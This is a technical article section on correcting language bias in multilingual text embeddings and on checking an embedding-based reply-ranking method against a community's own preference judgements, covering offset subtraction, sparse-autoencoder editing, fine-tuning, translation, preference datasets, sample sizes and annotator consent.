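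The language model would then keep its existing bias, which is usually towards the standard variety. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that all six models it tested tended to continue African American English text in mainstream English. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", for instance, five of the six preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room".

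Community members who write in dialect may not want a machine to do so. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English rated a chatbot using the dialect less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one using mainstream English. They also warn of cultural appropriation. Accepted posts only show how members respond to one another, not to a machine that imitates them, so a developer would have to ask members whether they want a model to write in their dialect.

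How much dialect should matter may also differ between the two steps of the method. Tang and colleagues accept that a patient's background can call for different medical information, since some conditions are more common in certain groups, but argue that phrasing should not lower the quality of the answers. By the same reasoning, dialect should have little effect on which earlier questions count as similar. It could still affect the score of a reply if members want replies in their own variety, although on a mixed forum this would again lower the scores of the minority's replies.

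## Methods for correcting the geometry

A developer whose encoder separates a community's languages can adjust the finished embeddings, train the encoder further, or translate the posts before embedding them. Removing a language offset takes little compute, but it does little for a forum where everyone writes Hausa, because a constant offset cancels out when the posts are compared with each other. If the encoder captures the similarities between Hausa posts poorly, further training and translation are the better options.

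The studies behind these methods measure performance on search, translation matching, sentence similarity, classification and clustering. None of them measures which of two replies a community would prefer. The search tests also count a text's translations as equally relevant, so an encoder scores higher by ignoring language, even where community members would care which language a text is in.

### With only embeddings and language labels

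The simplest correction, which Libovický, Rosa and Fraser proposed in 2020, averages the embeddings of all the texts in language ℓ and subtracts that average, μ_ℓ, from each of them:

x̃ = x − μ_ℓ

If each embedding is the sum of its content and a constant offset for its language, subtracting the language's average embedding removes the offset. It also removes the average content of the language's posts, which is a problem when people use their languages for different subjects. Suppose 80% of a forum's posts in language A are about pay and 20% are about health, while language B has the opposite mix. Suppose also that the squared distance between a pay post and a health post is 1.0, ignoring the offset. After the subtraction, a pay post in A is closer to a health post in B (a squared distance of 0.16) than to a pay post in B (0.36).

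A related method removes a direction instead of a mean. For each language, it finds the unit vector v_ℓ that accounts for the largest share of the embeddings' squared length, and deletes every text's component along it:

x̃ = x − (v_ℓ · x) v_ℓ

When an encoder's vectors all point in similar directions, v_ℓ is close to the direction of the mean, so the two methods should give similar results. An older method, All-but-the-Top, removes the largest principal components of all the texts' vectors pooled together, so it needs no language labels. It is also less selective, because a direction in which texts vary a lot may separate languages, subjects or both.

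A small community could run any of these on an ordinary laptop once it has its embeddings.

### With parallel text

SHIFT, the method that Jang and colleagues propose, measures the offset on parallel text, meaning the same passages in two languages. Let sᵢ be the embedding of passage i in the language of the queries, and tᵢ the embedding of its translation. The offset V is the average difference over N passages, and the method subtracts a fraction α of it from every stored document in the translation's language:

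V = (1/N) Σ (tᵢ − sᵢ)

x̃ = x − αV

Both halves of a pair have the same subject matter, so a difference in topics cannot leak into V. Jang and colleagues compared SHIFT with mean subtraction and the removal of each language's largest component. They used four search tests, with English queries and documents in 6 to 14 languages. These are the average nDCG@20 scores:

| Correction | embeddinggemma-300m | multilingual-e5-large | BGE-M3 |
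|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.758 | 0.633 | 0.715 |
| Mean of each language | 0.762 | 0.721 | 0.703 |
| Largest component of each language | 0.764 | 0.722 | 0.711 |
| SHIFT | 0.765 | 0.737 | 0.717 |

All three corrections help multilingual-e5-large a great deal. BGE-M3 had little offset before correction, and two of the three make it slightly worse. Jang and colleagues estimated the means and components for the simpler methods on parallel passages too, which a forum would not provide. The simpler methods could do worse there if the topics differ between languages.

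On identical passages, V is the difference between the two languages' means, so subtracting each language's mean leaves the same distances between texts as subtracting V in full. The search scores can still differ, because cosine similarity rescales the vectors to length one and mean subtraction also removes a component that the languages share. This probably explains BGE-M3's loss, since its best α was 1.

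For multilingual-e5-large, the best α was 0.6. Jang and colleagues chose these values from the averages on the same four tests, which slightly inflates SHIFT's results. Still, SHIFT beat the uncorrected embeddings at every α they tried. The gains were larger for some other query languages. With Chinese queries on Belebele, multilingual-e5-large's score rose from 0.321 to 0.825. On NeuCLIR, a collection that does not rely on translated passages, its score with English queries rose only from 0.409 to 0.448, and BGE-M3's fell by 0.002.

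Jang and colleagues used 533,000 machine-translated passages, far more than most small languages have, but estimating an average offset takes far fewer. If the differences for individual pairs scatter around V at an average squared distance of 0.4, an estimate of V from N pairs has an expected squared error of 0.4/N, or 0.0004 with 1,000 pairs. The FLORES collection has enough translated sentences for this in 200 languages. The greater risk is that an offset measured on its careful prose doesn't fit casual posts.

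The pairs also reveal how much of the problem subtraction can solve, because

average ‖tᵢ − sᵢ − V‖² = average ‖tᵢ − sᵢ‖² − ‖V‖²

If the average squared distance between translations is 1.0 and ‖V‖² is 0.6, the best possible subtraction reduces that average to 0.4. The remaining distance varies from text to text, and some of it comes from texts whose meaning the encoder failed to capture.

Where the offset is constant, even a partial correction improves acceptance density considerably. In the hypothetical forum with a 90 to 10 split, the offset added 0.8 to squared distances between languages. An α of 0.6 leaves (1 − 0.6)² = 16% of that, or about 0.13. Two equally suitable replies, one in each language, then score 0.598 in the majority language and 0.526 in the minority language, up from 0.568 and 0.261.

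### With a trained feature dictionary

*LANGSAE EDITING* describes a more elaborate correction, LangSAE. It trains a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each embedding as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary and then rebuilds the embedding from them. For multilingual-e5-large, the dictionary has 262,144 features, and each text keeps its 4,096 strongest. The method sets some of these to zero before rebuilding:

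z = top-k(ReLU(E(x)))

z′ᵢ = 0 if feature i is in S_ℓ, otherwise z′ᵢ = zᵢ

x̃ = D(z′)

Here E and D are the two halves of the network, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The set S_ℓ contains the features that are active in at least 99.9% of texts in language ℓ but fall below that share in every other language. It also contains every feature that reaches that share in two or more languages.

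The test used Belebele passages in ten languages, all in one pool. The table shows nDCG@20 for multilingual-e5-large:

| Query language | No correction | All-but-the-Top | LangSAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.732 | 0.709 | 0.764 |
| Spanish | 0.686 | 0.669 | 0.750 |
| Japanese | 0.512 | 0.550 | 0.712 |
| Arabic | 0.485 | 0.419 | 0.681 |
| Hindi | 0.384 | 0.373 | 0.448 |
| Chinese | 0.340 | 0.418 | 0.695 |
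| Average of ten languages | 0.536 | 0.539 | 0.653 |

All-but-the-Top raised scores for some languages but lowered them for others, including English, while LangSAE raised them for all ten. On XQuAD, the score for English queries fell from 0.850 to 0.821 with All-but-the-Top and rose to 0.875 with LangSAE. Rebuilding the embeddings without removing any features raised the Belebele average only to 0.541, so removing features accounts for nearly all of the gain. For another encoder, jina-embeddings-v3, LangSAE raised the average only from 0.540 to 0.543.

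The paper attributes the improvement to removing language identity, but one of its experiments complicates this explanation. Removing only the features specific to one language lowered the average to 0.518. The gain appeared when the method also removed features that are almost always active in several languages, and knowing that such a feature is active does little to identify a text's language. Its strength could still differ between languages, or it could reflect a shared script, as the paper suggests.

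The result is also sensitive to the threshold. At 99.7%, the average falls to 0.482, below that of the uncorrected embeddings, and at 99.5% it falls to 0.087. A small community would struggle to set the threshold, because with 1,000 sample texts the difference between 99.9% and 99.7% is only two texts.

Training the dictionary took about 96 million segments and six hours on eight graphics processors. The training data excluded texts under 250 subwords, which would rule out most forum replies, although the method worked on the benchmarks' short questions. SHIFT needs much less data and computation and appears to do at least as well. With Hindi queries on Belebele, it raised multilingual-e5-large's score from 0.534 to 0.808, whereas LangSAE reached 0.448 from a lower starting score. The two studies used different pools of languages, so this comparison is rough.

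### Posts without a clean label

Mean subtraction, SHIFT and LangSAE all require a language label for each post. Software can usually supply these labels for ordinary text. When Jang and colleagues replaced the true labels with predictions from FastText, a language identifier, SHIFT's average over five collections fell only from 0.613 to 0.600, still well above the 0.499 without correction. On NeuCLIR, however, FastText labelled only half the documents correctly, and more than two thirds of the gain disappeared.

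A code-mixed post has no correct label, and correcting the other posts can make its position worse. In the hypothetical forum, 40% of the accepted replies are in English, 30% are in Hindi and 30% are mixed, with mixed text halfway between the two languages. Before any correction, the median rule sets 2σ² to 1.2, and a mixed reply scores 0.64, compared with 0.58 for an equally suitable English reply and 0.54 for a Hindi one. Subtracting the full offset from the Hindi posts, while treating mixed posts as English and keeping the same bandwidth, moves the Hindi posts to the same region as the English ones. The English and Hindi replies both rise to 0.68, but the mixed reply stays at 0.64, now the lowest score, because mixed posts remain half an offset away from that region. (Recalculating the bandwidth would lower all three scores but leave the mixed reply last.) Labelling every mixed post as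 Hindi gives the same result, and labelling some each way also pushes the mixed posts apart from one another.

A developer could instead scale the offset by each post's share of Hindi before subtracting it. That would work only if the encoder places mixed text between the languages, and an offset measured on Devanagari text may not fit romanised Hindi. The three-way training that Mazumder and colleagues tested requires training sentences in all three forms, but no labels when scoring replies.

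A language identifier will often label dialect posts as the standard language, which leaves the dialect's own shift uncorrected. Rewriting dialect posts in the standard language could provide a separate V for the dialect, but the subtraction would not remove the effect of the dialect's irregular spellings. Correction also discards a signal that community members may value, such as a local word for bread rolls. One compromise would be to correct the embeddings of questions when looking for similar contexts, but leave the embeddings of replies unchanged.

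### Fine-tuning on 10,000 noisy pairs

Retraining can improve distances within a language, which subtracting an offset cannot. *Less is More* reports the Armenian experiment in which 10,000 synthetic pairs greatly improved multilingual E5. The researchers had the language model Gemma-2-27B translate the titles and bodies of English Reddit posts, then trained the encoder to match each title with its body. They also averaged the weights of each trained encoder with those of the original. These are the average scores over four Armenian benchmarks:

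| Training pairs | Multilingual E5 | Multilingual E5, averaged with original | EmbeddingGemma | EmbeddingGemma, averaged with original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3 | – | 52.4 | – |
| 10,000 | 76.1 | 76.4 | 62.7 | 67.2 |
| 100,000 | 76.3 | 79.2 | 69.0 | 72.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 73.9 | 79.0 | 70.3 | 77.1 |

Training on 10,000 pairs raises multilingual E5's average score by about 12 points, and training on a million adds at most three more. Without weight averaging, the largest dataset gives worse results than the smallest. The paper concludes that the benefit levels off early, but this depends on the encoder, since EmbeddingGemma keeps improving up to a million pairs. In a further experiment in Georgian, training on 10,000 pairs raised multilingual E5's score on a standard benchmark from 71.0 to 76.2.

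The translations were so poor that correcting a sample of 100 pairs took roughly 70 edits per 100 words, yet carefully curated pairs gave almost the same average as the noisy ones (76.1 in both cases). However, the researchers had already filtered the noisy pairs, keeping a translation only if multilingual E5 itself gave it a cosine similarity above 0.85 with the English original. About half of the two million pairs passed all the checks. In a language that the encoder handles poorly, such a filter could reject good translations and keep bad ones.

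Computing power is a smaller obstacle. The experiments ran on a supercomputer with 16 processors, each handling 512 pairs at a time. If all 16 worked on each update, 10,000 pairs filled fewer than two batches, and training took about ten updates in total.

The method needs no language labels after training, but the encoder learns nothing about mixed-language or dialect posts unless the training pairs include some. Translation also made the casual Reddit posts too formal. A forum with several thousand threads could instead try pairing its own thread titles with their opening posts, which would preserve the members' spelling and language mixing. Either kind of pair trains the encoder to group texts by topic, but not to separate agreement from disagreement.

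### Training on several translations at once

Parallel data usually pairs English with one other language at a time. For a forum that mixes Hausa and French, the two languages then come together only through English. Fazili and Goswami (2026), in *Enhancing Multilingual Embeddings via Multi-Way Parallel Text Alignment*, used rows of four translations instead. They took about 76,000 English sentences from Wikipedia and film subtitles, and a translation model put each into three languages drawn at random from French, German, Spanish, Hindi, Chinese and Japanese. The contrastive loss for sentence i, with embedding zᵢ, is

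−(1/|P(i)|) Σₚ log [ e^(zᵢ · zₚ/τ) / Σₐ e^(zᵢ · zₐ/τ) ]

where p runs over the set P(i) of its translations and a runs over the unrelated sentences in the batch, in every language. Because the unrelated sentences include some in i's own language, training pushes each sentence closer to its translations than to other text in the same language, as strong cross-lingual alignment requires. A second term penalises movement away from the original embeddings, to limit damage to what the network already knew.

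The translation-matching scores for XLM-R, averaged over eight tests, were:

| Training data | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 21.0 |
| English and one other language per row | 75.1 |
| Four languages per row, same number of sentence pairs | 89.4 |
| Four languages per row, six times as many pairs | 92.2 |
| As above, but only English sentences serve as anchors | 36.6 |

Rows of four clearly beat English-centred pairs. Most of the apparent gain from more data comes from one German–English test, where the smaller dataset did unusually badly. The smaller dataset did slightly better than the full one on the other seven tests, so a small amount of data was again enough.

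The gains are much smaller for an encoder already well trained on sentences. With about 10,000 rows, multilingual E5's score rose from 96.0 to 96.3, and English-centred pairs lowered it to 95.6. Translation-matching scores also cannot show whether the training reduced same-language preference. Fazili and Goswami acknowledge earlier work by Wu and Dredze that found limited gains from multi-way text.

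Some languages outside the training data also benefited. On a test of grouping African news articles by topic, XLM-R's score rose from 43 to 60 for Amharic and from 17 to 62 for Hausa. But on another version of the test, the Hausa score fell from 50 to 24, so a community cannot rely on this kind of transfer.

The main requirement is a translation model that handles the community's languages reasonably well, and Fazili and Goswami did not examine how much the model's quality matters. Existing parallel text may help. Shen, Lai and colleagues (2025) assembled a corpus in 113 languages, with text aligned across up to 50 of them. They found that language models trained on it did better than those trained on unaligned text, but they did not train encoders.

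If a small language already has a good encoder, a developer can use parallel text to link that encoder to those of other languages without retraining. *Multi-Way Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that, before alignment, separately trained encoders for ten languages could match hardly any translated sentences from TED talks. Rotating each space onto another helped substantially, and rotating all of them onto a shared reference helped more. A pure rotation leaves every distance within a language unchanged, so it cannot harm a forum that mostly uses that language. Rotation does not help with code-mixed sentences, which no single-language encoder handles well.

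### Ready-made multilingual encoders

A community that cannot train anything can look for a better general encoder. In *ML-Embed*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) present a family of encoders with 140 million to 8 billion parameters and release all the models, data and code. They report new records on 9 of 17 MTEB benchmarks, with particularly strong results in low-resource languages.

Some of those records were set against few other models. According to *ML-Embed*, Paper Notes' summary of the paper, the largest model beat the previous best Polish score by 23 points, but only one earlier model had full results for Polish. On the broadest multilingual benchmark, the largest model scored 66.8, compared with 72.3 for the leading model.

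According to its documentation, CodeFuse AI's *ML-Embed-0.6B*, one of the smaller models, lets users drop some of its layers or keep only the first part of each vector, with some loss of quality. That could suit a community with little hardware. But the model builds on Qwen3-0.6B, so it presumably uses the same tokenizer, which splits Odia into about ten times as many pieces as English.

Encoders trained on translated search data may also transfer poorly to languages outside that data. Hugging Face's *mDenseOn with the mLateOn* compares two models trained on English and eight translated languages. On MIRACL, a multilingual search test, the model with one vector per text averaged 57.4 in languages left out of their search training, while the model with many vectors per text averaged 67.6. Acceptance density requires one vector per text, so it has to use the kind of model that scored lower.

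### Translating posts into English first

Translation avoids the embedding geometry of the small language. A developer translates the accepted posts and the candidate replies into English, embeds the translations with a strong English encoder and ranks the candidates. This removes most of the language offset and subword fragmentation, and it lets the developer use an encoder tuned for stance with Blair and colleagues' method. It needs no language labels if the translator can handle mixed-language text. The preference pair can still contain the original replies, so the language model trains on the community's own words.

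Litschko and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison. In their test on German dialects, translating the documents into standard German improved search far more than training a retriever on dialect did. The documents were Wikipedia articles, and forum posts may benefit less. Goworek and colleagues point out that translation introduces errors, slows large systems down and does not guarantee that the translated text's vectors will fit the space used for ranking.

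Translation errors are more dangerous when a developer translates a reply before embedding it than when they occur in training data. In the Armenian experiment, errors in individual pairs could average out over thousands of others, but an error in a translated reply directly affects that reply's score. If the translator misses the *mat* in "HR ko email mat karo", the advice not to email HR becomes advice to email them.

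Even an accurate translation can remove what members care about. *Tu as tort* and *vous avez tort* both become "you are wrong" in English, so they have identical embeddings and the same acceptance density. The manual check in *Less is More*, which covered translation out of English, found idioms translated literally and common nouns mistaken for names. Such mistakes are especially likely with a forum's private vocabulary. In some eating-disorder communities, for example, "ana" means anorexia, but a translator could easily take it for a woman's name.

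A developer could limit these losses by translating only the questions. Finding similar threads depends mostly on the subject, which translation usually preserves, and the density score could then use the replies in their original wording. On a mixed-language forum, the developer would still have to correct the replies for the offset or compare candidates only within one language.

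## Checking an encoder against a community's own judgements

An encoder can do well on search, translation matching and sentence similarity and still rank replies in an order that no member of the community would agree with. Search scores are useful for a first screen, but the final choice of encoder should depend on whether acceptance density ranks replies as members do. Gerard and Volkova could test this on English Reddit forums because they could use votes as members' judgements. Most communities would have to collect the judgements themselves, but a few hundred are enough to start.

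### Setting up the test

The developer takes recent questions from the forum, removes their threads from the stored pool, and has the language model write several replies to each question. Members see two replies to the same question in random order and choose the one they would rather see posted. The developer then computes the acceptance density of both replies and counts how often the chosen reply scores higher.

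The two replies need to differ in ways that members care about, which ordinary sampling doesn't ensure. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) had 21 language models answer everyday questions. Only 15% of sets of four replies from the same model included one that leaned towards traditional values. When they used a single prompt to request four replies with diverse values, the figure rose to 60%.

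The developer must not use the judgements for training or to choose k, the bandwidth or the strength of an offset correction. If a developer tries ten encoders that all have a true accuracy of 60% on 200 pairs, the best could easily score 64 or 65% by luck. Testing only the winner on a second set of judgements gives a fairer estimate. The developer should also try simple rules on the same pairs, such as always picking the longer reply or the one closest to the question. If such a rule does as well as acceptance density, the accepted posts are not improving the predictions.

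### How many judgements

With n independent pairs and an accuracy of p, the 95% margin of error is approximately

±1.96 √( p(1 − p)/n )

At 60% accuracy, the margin of error is about 7 points with 200 pairs and about 3.4 with 800. Two hundred pairs are therefore enough to tell 60% accuracy from guessing, but too few to tell 55% from guessing. When two languages are compared using 200 pairs each, the margin of error for the difference is almost 10 points.

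Comparing two encoders takes fewer judgements, because both can score the same pairs. Mire and colleagues used McNemar's test to compare reward models' accuracy on two versions of the same texts. The test counts only the pairs where exactly one of the two results is right. Suppose that, out of 200 pairs, a corrected encoder is right on 30 that the original gets wrong, and wrong on 14 that the original gets right. The test statistic is (30 − 14)²/(30 + 14) = 5.8, above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. The improvement is 8 percentage points, which would not be significant if each encoder had scored a different 200 pairs.

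These margins are too narrow if a few people supply most of the judgements. If ten members judge 20 pairs each and results from the same person have a correlation of 0.05, the 200 pairs carry about as much information as 103 independent ones. Asking 50 members for four judgements each is better.

A single overall accuracy can also hide a failure. These are hypothetical results for a forum that uses English and Hausa:

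| Replies in the pair | Pairs | Accuracy (%) | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both English | 400 | 66 | ±4.6 |
| Both Hausa | 200 | 54 | ±6.9 |
| One of each, members prefer the English one | 100 | 90 | ±5.9 |
| One of each, members prefer the Hausa one | 100 | 25 | ±8.5 |
| All pairs | 800 | 61 | ±3.4 |

The method is barely better than guessing within Hausa, and it usually picks the English reply when members prefer the Hausa one, even though the overall result looks like a modest success. Code-mixed and dialect replies need their own rows. Members should label them, since language identifiers often misclassify dialect as the standard language. If a tenth of a forum's posts are in dialect, a random sample of 200 pairs would contain about 20 dialect pairs, with a margin of error of 21 points, so the developer has to collect more dialect pairs deliberately.

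### The same reply in two varieties

Measuring accuracy within each language does not reveal a shift that affects the scores of all replies in that language equally. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with reward models and language models used as judges, which scored the same questions and replies in 23 languages. Many of them picked the better reply more than 90% of the time. But when Zhou and colleagues accepted every reply above a fixed score, acceptance rates differed between languages by up to 43 percentage points. One reward model picked the better reply in 93% of English pairs and 87% of Ukrainian pairs, but accepted 23% of the English replies and 67% of the Ukrainian ones.

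Languages with less web text tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of −0.81 for reward models. Acceptance density, however, would more likely disadvantage a minority language, so a developer cannot assume the direction of the error.

A paired-variety control measures the shift directly. Bilingual members write the same reply in varieties A and B, and the developer scores both versions against the same question. Over n replies, the average gap is

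G = (1/n) Σ [ log D(rᵢ in A | hᵢ) − log D(rᵢ in B | hᵢ) ]

The content is the same, so any gap comes from the form. In the earlier dialect example, densities of 0.596 and 0.508 give a gap of 0.16. If the gaps for individual replies have a standard deviation of 0.3, 50 replies are enough to estimate G to within 0.08. G is easiest to interpret when compared with the average gap between preferred and rejected replies in the same variety. If that average is only 0.10, writing in the majority's variety raises a reply's score more than being the preferred reply does.

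An average near zero can also mislead, because an offset might favour Hausa replies to Hausa questions and English replies to English questions, and the two effects would cancel. The offset's direction can also depend on the task, as in Yang's tests of reward models, so the developer should report G separately by the question's language and topic.

Community members should write both versions, because unnatural text from conversion software can distort the scores, as may have happened in Mire and colleagues' tests.

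Members should also say which version they prefer, since a gap in density is not always an error. *Do LLMs Model Human Linguistic Variation?* (Choudhary, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) studied sentences in which a Hindi speaker can use either a Hindi verb or an English verb with *karna* ("do"). Both forms are grammatical, but speakers have preferences between them that language models did not reliably predict. If members prefer one form, its density should be higher.

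A third version with the advice reversed, such as "HR ko email mat karo" ("Don't email HR"), tests whether the score changes with meaning. If switching language variety changes the score more than reversing the advice does, the encoder is unsuitable for scoring that forum's replies.

### Community Alignment and PLURAL

Developers can run a rough check with existing preference data before asking community members for anything. The largest open multilingual collection is Community Alignment, which Zhang, Milli and colleagues at Meta first released in 2025. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. About 66% of the comparisons are in Italian, French, Portuguese or Hindi, and the rest are in English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so developers can measure disagreement.

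A developer could use the replies that some annotators preferred as the accepted pool, then test whether density in that pool predicts which replies other annotators prefer. This would show whether the link between density and preference holds in Hindi, for example. But the annotators come from all over a country and judged replies written by a language model, so a good result would be weak evidence about the norms of a particular forum.

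PLURAL, which Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, released in July 2026, covers more countries but has no human judgements of replies. They took 100 people from each of 20 countries who had answered a large international survey of values. Language models turned each person's answers into imagined questions to a chatbot, each with a reply the person would presumably prefer and one they would not. The countries are Bosnia and Herzegovina, Brazil, Canada, China, Czechia, Germany, Iceland, India, Japan, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Malaysia, New Zealand, North Macedonia, Portugal, Russia, Sweden, the United States, Venezuela and Zimbabwe. (Agarwal and colleagues give the total as about 500,000 triplets, but 2,000 people with five triplets for each of 41 groups of questions make 410,000.)

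PLURAL includes the values of people in Zimbabwe and Kyrgyzstan, but all its text is in English, so it cannot test how an encoder handles Shona or Kyrgyz. It does offer some evidence that embeddings contain information about values. For each person, Agarwal and colleagues averaged the differences between the embeddings of preferred and dispreferred replies. A classifier trained on these averages identified the person's country, out of five, 78% of the time. Acceptance density uses no trained classifier and compares single replies, so it may not pick up the same information.

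Agarwal and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B on each dataset and compared its answers with published scores for national cultures. PLURAL reduced the error by 27.7% for India. Community Alignment gave a moderate reduction for India and none for Brazil, despite having more training examples for both. In a blind comparison, evaluators chose the PLURAL model's reply with an estimated probability of 0.62 in India and 0.52 in Brazil, and only the Indian result was statistically significant.

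The comparison favours PLURAL because evaluators chose the reply more typical of their country's values rather than the one they preferred. PLURAL was built to represent such values, whereas Community Alignment records preferences of all kinds. Agarwal and colleagues could not find enough evaluators in Malaysia or Zimbabwe on the recruitment platform they used, and researchers working with a small language community would face the same problem.

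### M-RewardBench and later collections

*M-REWARDBENCH* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first multilingual benchmark for reward models, made by translating an English benchmark into 23 languages with Google Translate. People then checked the translations and removed unsuitable items. Zhou and colleagues, who used the benchmark for their 23-language comparison, describe it as professionally translated by humans. If the machine translation left errors or stiff phrasing, these may explain some of the score differences Zhou and colleagues found between languages.

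The larger problem for testing a community's encoder is that the preferences in M-RewardBench come from the English original. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* that a reward model's M-RewardBench score hardly predicted how well a language model trained with it did on cultural tests. Their own benchmark, CARB, predicted this much better. It has 8,576 items in ten languages: Arabic, Chinese, English, German, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Spanish, Thai and Vietnamese.

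However, CARB is a poor choice for validating an encoder, because it used embedding similarity to a reference text to determine which replies could count as correct or incorrect. An encoder might therefore do well merely by agreeing with the one used in that selection.

More recent collections contain judgements by people who use the language. *IndoPref* (2025) has 522 prompts written by fluent Indonesian speakers, along with human preferences between replies to them. *mR3* (2025) used it alongside M-RewardBench to test multilingual reward models. *PARIKSHA*, by Watts, Gumma and colleagues, gathered 90,000 human evaluations in ten Indian languages. AI4Bharat's *Indic LLM-Arena* collects votes on replies in several Indian languages and in code-mixed text, which most preference collections leave out.

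The French government's arena is much larger. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 250,000 votes by February 2026, with 89% of the material in French. The site is expanding to other countries, starting with Denmark.

None of Community Alignment, PLURAL, M-RewardBench, CARB or *IndoPref* includes preferences between replies in Hausa, Yoruba, Swahili, Amharic, Somali, Kinyarwanda, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala, Quechua or Romansh. Running the test for speakers of these languages requires collecting new judgements.

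### Who should judge, and at what cost

Speakers of a small language can produce many judgements quickly. For *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025) collected 12,890 preferences from about 1,680 Basque speakers in 14 days. That is nearly eight each, so about 26 people could supply 200. Participants judged content and language quality separately because some models wrote poor Basque. An encoder test should also separate the two, or community members may reject good advice because of its grammar.

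Prizes for activity increased participation but also attracted people who voted carelessly to win, and the researchers had to find and ban these voters. Basque has unusually strong institutions for its size, so other communities may find recruitment harder.

A company could afford to pay people fairly for a test of this size, but a volunteer forum might not be able to. If three members judge each of 200 pairs and each judgement takes three minutes, the work takes 30 hours. At the $28 to $90 an hour that Zhang, Milli and colleagues paid, that would cost between $840 and $2,700. Termignon and colleagues rely on unpaid volunteers, but volunteers select themselves. Their site also has no accounts, which makes it hard to tell whether a few people cast many of the votes.

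Outside annotators who speak the language are easier to hire, but they may not know why a forum dislikes a reply that seems polite. Language models are cheaper still, but their judgements can differ from those of native speakers. In *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), native speakers of ten African languages usually rated educational answers higher than GPT-5.2 did, with larger discrepancies for Yoruba and Zulu. Each answer was rated on its own, so the speakers and the model might still agree on which of two replies is better. A developer who has checked a language model against community members in each language could use it to extend the members' judgements, but not to replace them.

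Community members need to know how their judgements will be used and be able to refuse. Termignon and colleagues ask users to tick a box agreeing to the reuse of their data, and exclude about 5% of conversations because they may contain personal information. Consent from the members who judge the stored posts does not cover the people who wrote them. Gerard and Volkova call for openness about how a project uses community data, a way to opt out where feasible, and consultation before anyone deploys a model in a mental health forum.

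### When members disagree

Members sometimes disagree, which limits the accuracy that any method can reach. Suppose that in every pair, 80% of members prefer the same reply. Two random members then agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, and a perfect predictor of the majority matches a single member's choice only 80% of the time. An accuracy of 60% is therefore a third of the way from guessing (50%) to the maximum (80%). The developer can estimate this limit by having several members judge some of the pairs.

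Groups within a community can also disagree with each other. Suppose 70% of members prefer blunt advice, 30% prefer gentle advice, and acceptance density always favours the blunt reply. Overall accuracy is 70%, higher than density achieved on most of the Reddit forums, but it is 100% for the first group and zero for the second. Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that the values people preferred in a reply varied widely within each country, so people who share a language may not share preferences. The developer should report accuracy by group of members as well as by the language of the replies, if members are willing to say which group they belong to.

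### Unlabelled posts or a small labelled set

The case for unlabelled posts is strongest where a community is large and asking its members would be expensive or harmful. Posts also cover far more situations than a few hundred comparisons. But a large number of posts does not make up for a biased encoder. At 60% accuracy, about 4,000 of 10,000 density-ranked pairs are the wrong way round. If the errors are scattered, DPO can still learn the general tendency. If most of them rank English above Hausa, adding pairs trains the language model to reproduce that bias more reliably, and the bias can't be detected from the unlabelled posts alone.

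A small labelled set can reveal such a bias, though it is probably too small to train a language model on its own. Blair and colleagues needed about 50 comparisons per topic to learn which directions in an embedding matter to voters, so a community with 400 judgements might be able to cover four main topics with 200 and keep the other 200 for testing.

For most small or mixed-language communities, it is therefore better to collect the labels first and use density only where it passes a check against them. In the English and Hausa example, a developer could use density to rank pairs of English replies, but should discard the mixed pairs and ask members to judge the Hausa ones. A forum whose norms change would also need fresh judgements from time to time.

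Some support forums cannot safely ask their members to judge the replies. Moderators or clinicians could do it instead, but the test would then measure agreement with them, and they may value caution more than members do.
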